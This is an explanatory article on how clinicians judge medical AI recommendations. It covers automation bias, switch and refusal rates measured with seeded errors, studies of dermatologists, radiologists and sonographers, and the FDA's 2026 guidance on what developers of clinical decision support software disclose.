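# Trust in medical AI: when clinicians and patients can judge a system's recommendations

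## What it means to judge an AI recommendation

Medical AI is software that has learned patterns from patient records, images or text and applies them to a new patient. It may label an X-ray, estimate the risk of an infection or write a paragraph on possible causes of a rash. Any such output that bears on a diagnosis or treatment is a recommendation, and software that gives clinicians recommendations is called clinical decision support. Much of this software is older than AI and runs on fixed rules. In most uses, a doctor or nurse still makes the decision and is responsible for it, so hospitals rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Catching them takes critical judgment, which means weighing the recommendation against independent evidence and being able to reject it.

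According to Scientific American, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had to judge a system's recommendation in an emergency department a few years ago. He was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis needs early treatment, and the charge nurse told him to room the patient at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, published in Manila Bulletin, reports that the situation changed only when a nearby physician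 stepped in.

Hart's objection held whether or not the woman had sepsis, because the standard treatment could have been wrong for her even if the alert was right. He could start the fluids as ordered, press for a different treatment, or set the alert aside. To choose well, he needed something to check the alert against.

### What each kind of system gives the clinician to check

The alert in Hart's hospital came from a risk score. Developers build the model behind such a score by training it on vital signs and other data from many past patients with and without sepsis, and it alerts staff to new patients at elevated risk, as Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) explains. A nurse who doubts the alert can examine the patient and read the chart, but the score alone doesn't show which values raised it. She also can't assume that the score is accurate. When outside researchers tested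 the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, it missed 67 percent of septic patients. Hanhart and Zohar's *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) cites that result, along with the model's score of 0.63 for telling septic patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. One classifier, IDx-DR, uses a photograph of the retina to decide whether to refer the patient for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it to do so without a physician's review. In Hanhart and Zohar's view, a clinician who wonders about the result has the photograph and the label but no way to check one against the other. Other images give clinicians more to check. Hanhart and Zohar recount an ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of one teaching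 hospital. A radiologist who disagreed with the software about a chest CT could scroll through neighboring slices, change the contrast and pull up earlier scans, but could do almost none of this with a single hand radiograph. Radiologists worked through their disagreements with the software in only one of the three departments. In the other two, they accepted its output without scrutiny or ignored it.

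A large language model (LLM) learns from text to answer in fluent prose. In principle, its answers give a doctor the most to check, because they contain separate claims (a diagnosis, a dose, a guideline) that the doctor can look up one by one. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who were training as general practitioners. The trainees compared answers with guidelines and with what they already knew, and opened the sources the model cited. Most had caught an LLM making something up, sometimes a reference that did not exist. Some also said they might be taken in by an answer because it was smooth and plausible.

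### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means letting a recommendation determine or change one's decision. It is behavior, and an observer can count it. Trust is an attitude, and definitions of it vary a good deal. A widely used definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 work on organizations, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* treats this definition as a leading basis for research on trust in AI. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. For example, a nurse who disbelieves an alert but follows it because the protocol requires her to is relying on it without trusting it.

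Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows recommendations that are right and rejects those that are wrong. Following a wrong one is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Some researchers define appropriate reliance more loosely. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes it as confidence that matches the system's actual reliability. A doctor can meet this standard and still follow wrong recommendations. If she knows that a system errs in one case out of ten and therefore always follows it, her confidence is about right, but she gives one patient in ten the wrong treatment.

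Underreliance gets less attention than its opposite, but it can be large. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had dermatologists make a diagnosis, see an AI system's advice and decide again. When the dermatologist had been wrong and the system was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. When the dermatologist had been right and the system was wrong, he or she stayed put in 487 of 569, or 86 percent. The second figure looks like good judgment until one reads it beside the first: these doctors mostly kept their own answer whatever the system showed. (Formal measures of reliance start from counts like these.)

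Automation bias and anchoring help to explain why people rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one has seen, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or oneself, so it can lead to either error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a scale of reliance. At the worst end, the clinician shows both tendencies, anchoring on the system's output and deferring to it whenever they disagree. At the other end, the clinician forms hypotheses before looking at the output and then treats it as one more piece of evidence. Sánchez has no data on how many clinicians are near either end.

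Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, gives an example from cardiology in which clinicians accepted a computer's false finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unneeded drugs. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

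Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both at once. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients. Every list contained one drug that was plainly unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts in some scenarios, flagged the unsafe drug in others, and in others missed the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one. With no alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1 percent of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3 percent, and misleading software raised it to 77.8 percent. Commission errors, in which students left out a safe drug, rose even more, from 7.4 percent of scenarios without alerts to 64.3 percent when the software wrongly flagged a safe drug.

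The researchers had told the students that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should double-check every time, and had built a standard drug reference into the program. The exact percentages may not carry over to a hospital ward, because the researchers staged the alerts without an AI and tested students rather than consultants. But the experiment shows that a warning and a drug reference are not enough to make people check. It also shows how much the absence of an alert can mislead them. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine calls a case normal, since a normal result gives the clinician no finding to dispute.

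### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Some philosophers think it is a mistake for hospitals and regulators to talk about "trustworthy AI". In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) describes a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans his burglary around it. The thief relies on her, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man in pain who goes back to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years does trust the doctor. On the accounts Hatherley draws on, trust differs from reliance because it involves a belief in the other party's goodwill, or at least in motives that take one's own interests into account. Trust also puts an obligation on the person trusted, who is to blame for letting one down. An AI system has no motives, and when a patient dies of a wrong diagnosis, people sensibly blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital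 rather than the system. Hatherley concludes that an AI system can be reliable, and that people can rely on it, but that this is not trust. He worries that if AI outperforms doctors, they will have to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, gives two replies to the complaint that medical AI is not trustworthy. The first is that on at least one account, Coeckelbergh's, calling an artificial agent trustworthy means only that people believe it will do what they expect of it, and a medical AI can meet that standard. Mainz does not insist on this account, because his main reply is "so what". He compares the complaint to complaining that a vintage sports car does not love its owner back. He argues that people mostly care whether the output is accurate and the performance consistent, and that if a system consistently does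 better than practitioners, all things considered, they ought to follow it.

For someone deciding how to respond to an AI's flag, Mainz seems right that the machine's lack of goodwill is irrelevant. But reliability is harder to establish than he suggests. According to Emory University, Shengpu Tang and colleagues examined a decade of research on AI that proposes treatments for sepsis and found that most of the papers, including their own, had let data from slightly later in a patient's stay leak into earlier decisions. The results looked excellent when the test data contained the same error. The researchers calculated that, in use, such systems would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. These were research models, and the papers describing them had passed peer review.

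Even sound performance figures describe a population, while the clinician has to judge a result for one patient. Hanhart and Zohar base their position on this difference. They adopt a thin definition from the philosophical literature, on which trusting a medical AI means relying on it while relaxing the monitoring of whatever makes it reliable. It is reasonable to trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital that bought the system in this sense, since all of them have made commitments and can answer for them. The output for a particular patient should only be relied on, and only as far as someone has checked it. The characteristic error they identify is to infer that a result must be right because the device has clearance and the hospital chose it. That inference fails however the dispute between Hatherley and Mainz is settled.

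### What a real check requires

To check a recommendation, a clinician needs evidence that does not come from the system, the knowledge to weigh it, the time and attention to do so, and the freedom to act on the answer. Having some of these does not make up for lacking another. Hart had the evidence and the knowledge, and he took the time to examine his patient, but he lacked the authority to change the order.

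Independent evidence can be a physical finding, an earlier scan, a laboratory value or a guideline. Asking an LLM whether it is sure, as some of the German trainees did, does not add independent evidence because the answer comes from the same source. Reading a paper it cites can, if the paper exists. Agreement can also mislead, since a clinician and a system may both miss the same small fracture. The radiologists in Lebovitz's study examined the software's output more closely when it differed from their own reading, and Hanhart and Zohar infer that a match can make a doctor feel surer without adding real support.

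Judging a recommendation takes knowledge of both medicine and the particular system. One trainee whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed said that noticing a wrong answer takes some knowledge. But doctors often turn to an LLM when their own knowledge runs out. Several trainees said that a general practitioner working alone is more tempted to accept an answer than a hospital doctor who can phone a senior colleague. Hanhart and Zohar compare the system with a drug. A prescriber doesn't need to know how a chemist makes the drug, but must know whom it suits and what harm it can do. Similarly, someone judging an AI recommendation must know which patients the developers trained the system on and the conditions under which it is known to fail.

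Checking a recommendation by looking through adjacent slices or reading a guideline takes minutes. A department that does not allow time for this has in practice decided that nobody will check, even if its policy requires it.

Freedom to disagree is the condition most open to dispute, because staff and management may describe it differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes how Ms. Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, doubted a sepsis alert but drew the patient's blood anyway. She said that overriding the alert required a physician's approval and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. The test came back negative. The hospital replied that such protocols are recommendations, not requirements, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Both accounts could be honest, but a nurse who believes she will have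 to answer for an override will tend to comply whatever the written policy is. A safety lead checking for this freedom therefore has to ask the nurses as well as read the policy.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Much research on clinical AI has looked for ways to make clinicians trust it more, but Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue for a different aim in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They screened 5,850 articles and kept 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, that tested what affects decisions made with AI. In 10 of 11 relevant studies, clinicians' prior attitudes to AI, such as how much they trusted it, predicted how often they accepted its recommendations. In 9 of 10, wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' performance. Clinicians accepted wrong advice less often than right advice, but they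 could not reliably tell the two apart. Together, these findings mean that raising trust across the board will also lead clinicians to follow more wrong recommendations.

When a doctor trusts a system matters more than how much she trusts it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a doctor and a system each get 80 of 100 cases right. In 15 cases only the system is right, and in another 15 only the doctor is. If she defers to the system in a fifth of these disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gains three cases and loses three. If she comes to trust the system more and defers in three fifths, she gains nine and loses nine, so she still gets 80 right. But if she defers in three fifths of the cases where the system is right and only one fifth of those where it is wrong, she gets 86 right. Deferring more often does help when the system is better than the doctor, and Mainz's duty to follow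 is most persuasive in that situation. Even then, if she defers without regard to who is right, she can at best match the system's accuracy, and to do so she must accept all of its errors.

Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more (they give the total as 16, so one count is off). Experts tended to trust AI less. Two studies found them less likely to follow wrong advice, though the same caution can lead them to reject correct advice. Explanations raised trust in some studies and lowered it in others, and sometimes made wrong advice more convincing.

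None of this justifies distrusting medical AI. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, physicians with access to the LLM GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians had limited time and little practice with the tool, but they evidently left a good deal of correct advice unused.

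Jackson and colleagues infer from separate findings that raising trust can cause harm. The inference is plausible, but none of their 45 studies tested whether a clinician's prior attitude to AI changed how well he or she performed. The studies also covered a narrow range of settings. Of the 45, 36 concerned diagnosis, 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, three used LLMs, and only two took place in real clinics. Jackson and colleagues want future studies to record what clinicians think of a system, what they do with its recommendations, and how well the clinician and the system perform, separately and together. Only five of the 45 measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

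## Measuring whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice

To find out whether clinicians can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, a tester has to know what they thought before the system answered. The clinician first looks at a case and commits to a judgment. The tester then shows the recommendation, and the clinician keeps or changes that judgment. Afterward, the tester scores the recommendation and the initial and final judgments against a reference answer, such as a biopsy result. Psychologists have long used this sequence to study how people take advice from one another, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it to build a measure of reliance on AI.

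Testing whether clinicians reject bad advice requires wrong recommendations, and a good system may not make enough of them. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a clinician is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. The clinician will be right and the system wrong in only about four cases, which is too few to show how well she resists bad advice. Testers therefore deliberately insert wrong recommendations, known as seeded errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the experiment with dermatologists mentioned earlier, each doctor judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions, and the researchers made the system misclassify five of them.

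Another way is to pick cases that a real system got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was right 86 percent of the time, but they chose each person's reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. The dermatologist study seeded errors at random, whereas a working classifier probably errs more often on ambiguous-looking lesions, which doctors also find hard. A test with random errors may therefore make clinicians look better at catching mistakes than they are.

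### Two rates from eight outcomes

The first judgment, the recommendation and the final judgment can each be right or wrong, so each case has eight possible outcomes. The 223 dermatologists made 5,352 judgments, and all eight outcomes occurred.

| First judgment | Recommendation | Final judgment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
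| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the first judgment and the recommendation were both right or both wrong. If a doctor and a system agree from the start and the doctor sticks to the answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or on herself. The other four outcomes yield two rates:

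- Switch rate = switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which the first judgment was wrong and the advice was right.
- Refusal rate = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first judgment was right and the advice was wrong.

(Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

In a hypothetical example, a doctor works through 100 cases, and her initial answer differs from the system's in 30. The system is right in 20 of these, and she switches to its answer in 14, so her switch rate is 70 percent. She is right in the other 10. She rejects the system's wrong advice in 6 of them, a refusal rate of 60 percent, and gives up her right answer in the other 4. Her net gain from the system is 14 minus 4, or 10 correct answers.

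A second doctor with the same 30 disagreements switches to the system's answer in only 10 of the 20 cases where it is right, but rejects all 10 pieces of wrong advice. A third doctor, who always follows the system, gains 20 cases and loses 10. All three doctors improve by 10 cases in 100, so the improvement alone doesn't show how well a doctor rejects wrong advice.

A clinician's measured rates are imprecise unless they are based on many cases. If a clinician refuses 6 out of 10 wrong recommendations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent. With 60 refusals out of 100, it narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent. A tester therefore needs many more wrong recommendations to judge individual clinicians than to estimate the rate for a whole department.

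Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach 100 percent on both rates, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. They propose instead that reliance is appropriate if the person and the system together do better than either alone. The dermatologists did not meet this standard. They were right in 64 percent of cases on their own and 65 percent with the system, which was right in 79 percent by itself. In the cases where they and the system had disagreed, they gained 139 correct answers and lost 82.

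### What accuracy, agreement and trust ratings leave out

The three invented doctors show why average accuracy cannot replace the two rates, but researchers still rely on it heavily. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Both agreement and switching increase when people follow the AI's advice, whether that advice is good or bad.

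Separating the cases with right advice from those with wrong advice helps, but not enough. When the system was right, the dermatologists ended up with the right answer in 70 percent of cases. When it was wrong, they did so in only 44 percent. Anyone who saw just their final answers would think that they had swallowed most of the bad advice. But in 543 of the 625 cases where both the system and the final answer were wrong, the dermatologist had been wrong already. The system talked them out of a right answer in 82 cases. With the first judgments on record, they look stubborn rather than gullible. (The 10 and 86 percent given earlier are their switch and refusal rates.)

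Merging the two rates into a single score also loses information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher switch rate than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower refusal rate than those who saw no explanation.

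Questionnaires are quicker than these methods, since a hospital can hand one out in five minutes, but people's reports of their reliance predict their behavior only moderately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of how much they relied on the AI and how often they followed it, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation between people. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, as one would hope of careful checkers. A manager who tried to raise low ratings would therefore be discouraging the people who check the evidence.

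Trust questionnaires, however well designed, don't measure whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can give a system high trust ratings simply because it tends to agree with them.

### How far a judgment moves

Clinicians often give an estimate rather than a yes or no, and the weight of advice measures how far the estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

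Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a lesion is malignant at 30 percent, the system puts it at 80, and she settles on 50. Her weight of advice is the fraction of the distance she moved toward the system's figure, which is (50 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 0.4. A value of 0 means that she didn't move, and 1 means that she adopted the system's figure. A negative value means that she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means that she moved past it.

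The formula is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because it then divides by zero. When they are close, a small change to the estimate can produce a very large value. Researchers handle these cases differently, for instance by dropping them or capping the result, so weights from different studies are not always comparable.

The weight of advice captures partial changes of opinion that the switch rate misses. The dermatologists answered on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"), and the researchers counted a malignant lesion as correctly judged only above 60. A doctor who moved from 20 to 50 after the system answered 80 would have moved halfway toward the advice but still counted as failing to switch. The switch rate could therefore have made the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were, though probably not by much, because their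 average weight of advice was only about 0.1.

The weight of advice doesn't by itself show whether the person should have changed their judgment, so a tester has to calculate it separately for right and wrong recommendations and compare the two. The dermatologists gave right advice more weight than wrong advice, but the difference was so small that both averages round to 0.1.

### Radiologists and a simulated system

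*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the early experiments with deliberate errors in AI-assisted image reading. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each image was a BI-RADS category that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

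| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

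The wrong suggestions probably did less harm than the inexperienced group's full drop of 60 percentage points, but the experiment can't show how much less. The researchers didn't record the radiologists' judgments before showing them the AI's suggestions, and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that they acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI. Some of the radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions even without AI. The right suggestions may also have raised the 79.7 percent above what these readers would have achieved alone.

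The conclusions are also limited because three in 10 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a product in routine use. This lowers any overall accuracy figure. The inexperienced radiologists' results work out at about 62 percent correct across the 40 mammograms. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong in one case out of 20, they would have got about 77 percent right. But their behavior might have changed, because people who often see errors may grow wary and people who almost never see one may stop checking. A single wrong suggestion could therefore influence readers more or less in a clinic than it did here. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can sway even experienced readers, but it provides little evidence about how many patients such suggestions harm.

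The scores also can't show whether the radiologists looked closely and then deferred to the AI, or barely looked at all. Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI (Radiological Society of North America, 2023), and another mammography study has since used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed cancers, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that at least part of the damage happens before readers begin to weigh the advice. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as "signals", which raise a hypothesis without settling it, and that seems a fair description of both studies.

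### Sonographers estimating the age of a fetus

Advice is harder to classify as right or wrong when it is a number, because hardly any estimate is exactly right. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the model with the clinician instead of with a fixed cutoff. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation made up of heat maps and similar images from the model's training data. The stages were at least 24 hours apart.

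The researchers counted a clinician as relying on the model if her new estimate was closer to the model's than her first one had been. Relying on the model was appropriate if its estimate was closer to the truth than her first one, and inappropriate if it was further away. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician first estimates 180 and the model estimates 210. The model is off by 10 days and she is off by 20, so she should move toward its estimate, and staying at 180 would be underreliance.

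The researchers acknowledge that reliance can count as appropriate under this definition even when it makes the clinician's estimate less accurate, because the measure covers only whether she was justified in changing her estimate. If she moves to 225, she is 15 days from the model's estimate instead of 30, so her reliance counts as appropriate, although her error has grown from 20 days to 25.

With the model's estimates, the clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7, and they relied on the model appropriately for 65.8 percent of images. When they also saw explanations, their average error was 14.3 days and their reliance was appropriate for 69.2 percent of images, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

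The 65.8 percent is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone could produce appropriate reliance in about half the cases. A clinician who ignored the model completely would still give slightly different answers a day later, and many of them would happen to land closer to the model's and count as reliance. Leaving a day between the judgments makes people less likely to simply repeat their first answer, but it adds this random variation.

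The clinicians in this study differed widely in how often they agreed with the model. On average, their estimates fell within the model's range for 70 percent of images in the second stage. Two clinicians agreed with the model every time, with or without explanations. Another agreed on only 29 percent of images without explanations and 37 percent with them. With explanations, one clinician's agreement rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. The effect of explanations on accuracy also varied widely. One clinician's average error shrank by about seven days, and another's grew by nearly five. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would benefit, although with 10 participants the study could have detected only a strong pattern. A safety lead who saw only the 70 percent average would not know that some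 staff always followed the model and need help doubting it, while others rarely followed it and need help using it.

The clinicians' estimates improved a good deal with the model's help, but by the end they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool in their own practice. Their comfort rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

The sonographers gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.65, against about 0.1 among the dermatologists. The task probably explains much of this difference. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and they aren't trained to judge age by eye, whereas dermatologists judge skin lesions as part of their regular work. The model was also far more accurate than the sonographers, so moving toward its estimate was usually sensible. Judging whether a low or high weight of advice is good or bad therefore requires knowing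 how accurate the clinicians and the system each are on that task.

### Which dermatologists relied on the system

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also tested whether doctors' attitudes and experience predict reliance, and found that trust did. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system had a higher switch rate and a lower refusal rate, meaning they accepted more advice, both good and bad. Jackson and colleagues had inferred this pattern from separate studies, and this study found it within one group of doctors.

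The link was weak, however. The paper reports that trust explains 24 percent of the variation in the switch rate and 21 percent in the refusal rate, but the test statistics printed beside those figures imply only about 6 and 4 percent. The doctors also rated their trust after judging the lesions, so some may have reported trusting the system because they had just followed its advice.

A general inclination to trust technology increased reliance by increasing trust in this particular system. More experienced dermatologists switched to the system's answer slightly less often and refused it slightly more often, which made them less likely to follow both bad and good advice. Doctors with more than five years' experience gained about as much accuracy from the system as those with less.

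Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and liking difficult mental work had no detectable effect on trust or on either rate, although the researchers had expected these traits to matter. A hospital therefore could not have used these personality questionnaires to identify the doctors who would catch the errors. The link between trust and reliance also did not depend on how confident a doctor was in the first judgment, at least when confidence was measured by how close the slider was to either end.

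The participants were volunteers, most of whom had answered a single mass email to a German professional association. Doctors with strong views on AI, for or against, may have been more likely to reply. The researchers had also told participants that the system was about 80 percent accurate. Even so, the study is better evidence about clinicians than most research on reliance, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people.

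### How the test can change the behavior it measures

Asking a clinician for a first judgment may change how she responds to the recommendation. She may want to defend the answer she has just recorded, and she may also have studied the image more closely than she would have with a recommendation already on the screen. Either would raise her refusal rate above its everyday level, and wanting to defend her answer would also lower her switch rate. This may partly explain the dermatologists' stubbornness. Whether clinicians should answer first in ordinary practice is a separate question, with its own evidence.

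To test whether making a first judgment affects how well clinicians catch bad advice, a study can randomly assign half of them to see the recommendation from the start and the other half to answer first without it. It can then compare the two groups' final answers on the same seeded errors. Switch and refusal rates can't be calculated for the group that sees the recommendation from the start, because nobody knows what they would have answered unaided. But if that group misses many more of the errors, making a first judgment helped the other group catch them. Raees and Papangelis found 20 experiments that asked for a first judgment and only four that showed the advice from the start (some did both).

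Reliance also changes as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decision-making, and only 51 addressed this change. They distinguish a system's immediate effect on a first-time user from the habituation effect, which is the difference between that user and someone who has had the system all along. A test done in a single session measures little more than the immediate effect.

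Even within one sitting, the order of the cases can affect how people respond to advice. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people skeptical of its later advice. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists instead saw 10 right suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have lowered their guard. The dermatologist study avoided this problem by shuffling right and wrong advice differently for each doctor, but shuffling cannot reproduce the effects of months of use. A clinician who rejects most of a system's errors in her first week may have stopped looking for them a year later, or she may have learned where the system tends to go wrong. Researchers would need to test her again on new cases to find out.

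## Deciding what clinicians must be told about the basis of a recommendation

A clinician can learn where a system fails by using it for months, or its developer can tell her before she starts. In the United States, what the developer tells her also helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition was that clinicians can review the basis of the software's recommendations for themselves, meaning the patient data, sources, method and validation results behind them.

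The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads this law. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one from January 6, which had replaced a version from 2022. The guidance is not binding. Software escapes device regulation only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
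2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as facts about a patient or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

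Software that fails a criterion counts as a device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Software that reads mammograms or retinal photographs fails the first criterion, and software that advises patients fails the third, so both stay under FDA oversight however much their developers disclose. The fourth criterion therefore matters most for software that advises clinicians based on charts and text.

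The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends, so software could meet it even if every doctor on a ward followed every recommendation. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had the means to check the alerts, but most still made errors when the alerts were wrong. The FDA says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that their software meets the criterion, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians reject wrong advice.

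### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians the following information in plain language, in the software or its labeling. Developers may use another approach if it also allows an independent review.

| What the developer discloses | What the clinician can judge with it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Whether the developer meant the software for this decision and this patient |
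| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Whether the chart contains the right values |
| General method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning | What kind of evidence supports the output |
| Data used in development | Whether it included patients like hers |
| Validation results and limits | How well the software performs for such patients, and which groups nobody has tested |
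| Missing, corrupted or unexpected values for this patient | Whether this particular output rests on incomplete data |

The FDA also gives examples, which are reproduced in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics. In one, software reads a woman's record, including the report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and discloses its purpose, intended users and overall performance. The FDA still classes it as a device. The doctor can't tell which items in the record the software uses or which of them led to this woman's recommendation. The doctor also doesn't know whether the developer tested the software on separate cases, or how the cases were spread across clinics, breast densities and ethnic groups. Without that information, the number of cases doesn't help the doctor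 decide whether the results apply to her patients.

In another example that passes, the software uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up, such as an office visit or a breathing test. It shows the patient's figures beside those of similar people and reports how many days of step data are missing. A doctor who sees an apparent fall in activity can find out whether the patient walked less or just left the tracker at home.

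Two further examples are programs that rank drugs, one for cancer and the other for depression, using a database of clinical studies. They differ mainly in what the clinician can look up. The cancer program passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program fails because it does neither.

These recommendations ask for less detail than the FDA once expected. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the 2022 disclosure requirements as virtually impossible to meet. The FDA now wants a level of detail suited to the user, with the information most relevant to the decision first and the rest available on request. That seems sensible, since a busy clinician won't read a long technical file. But a developer can shorten a summary by leaving out the groups for which the software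 works badly, and the mammogram example shows that a clinician can do little with what remains.

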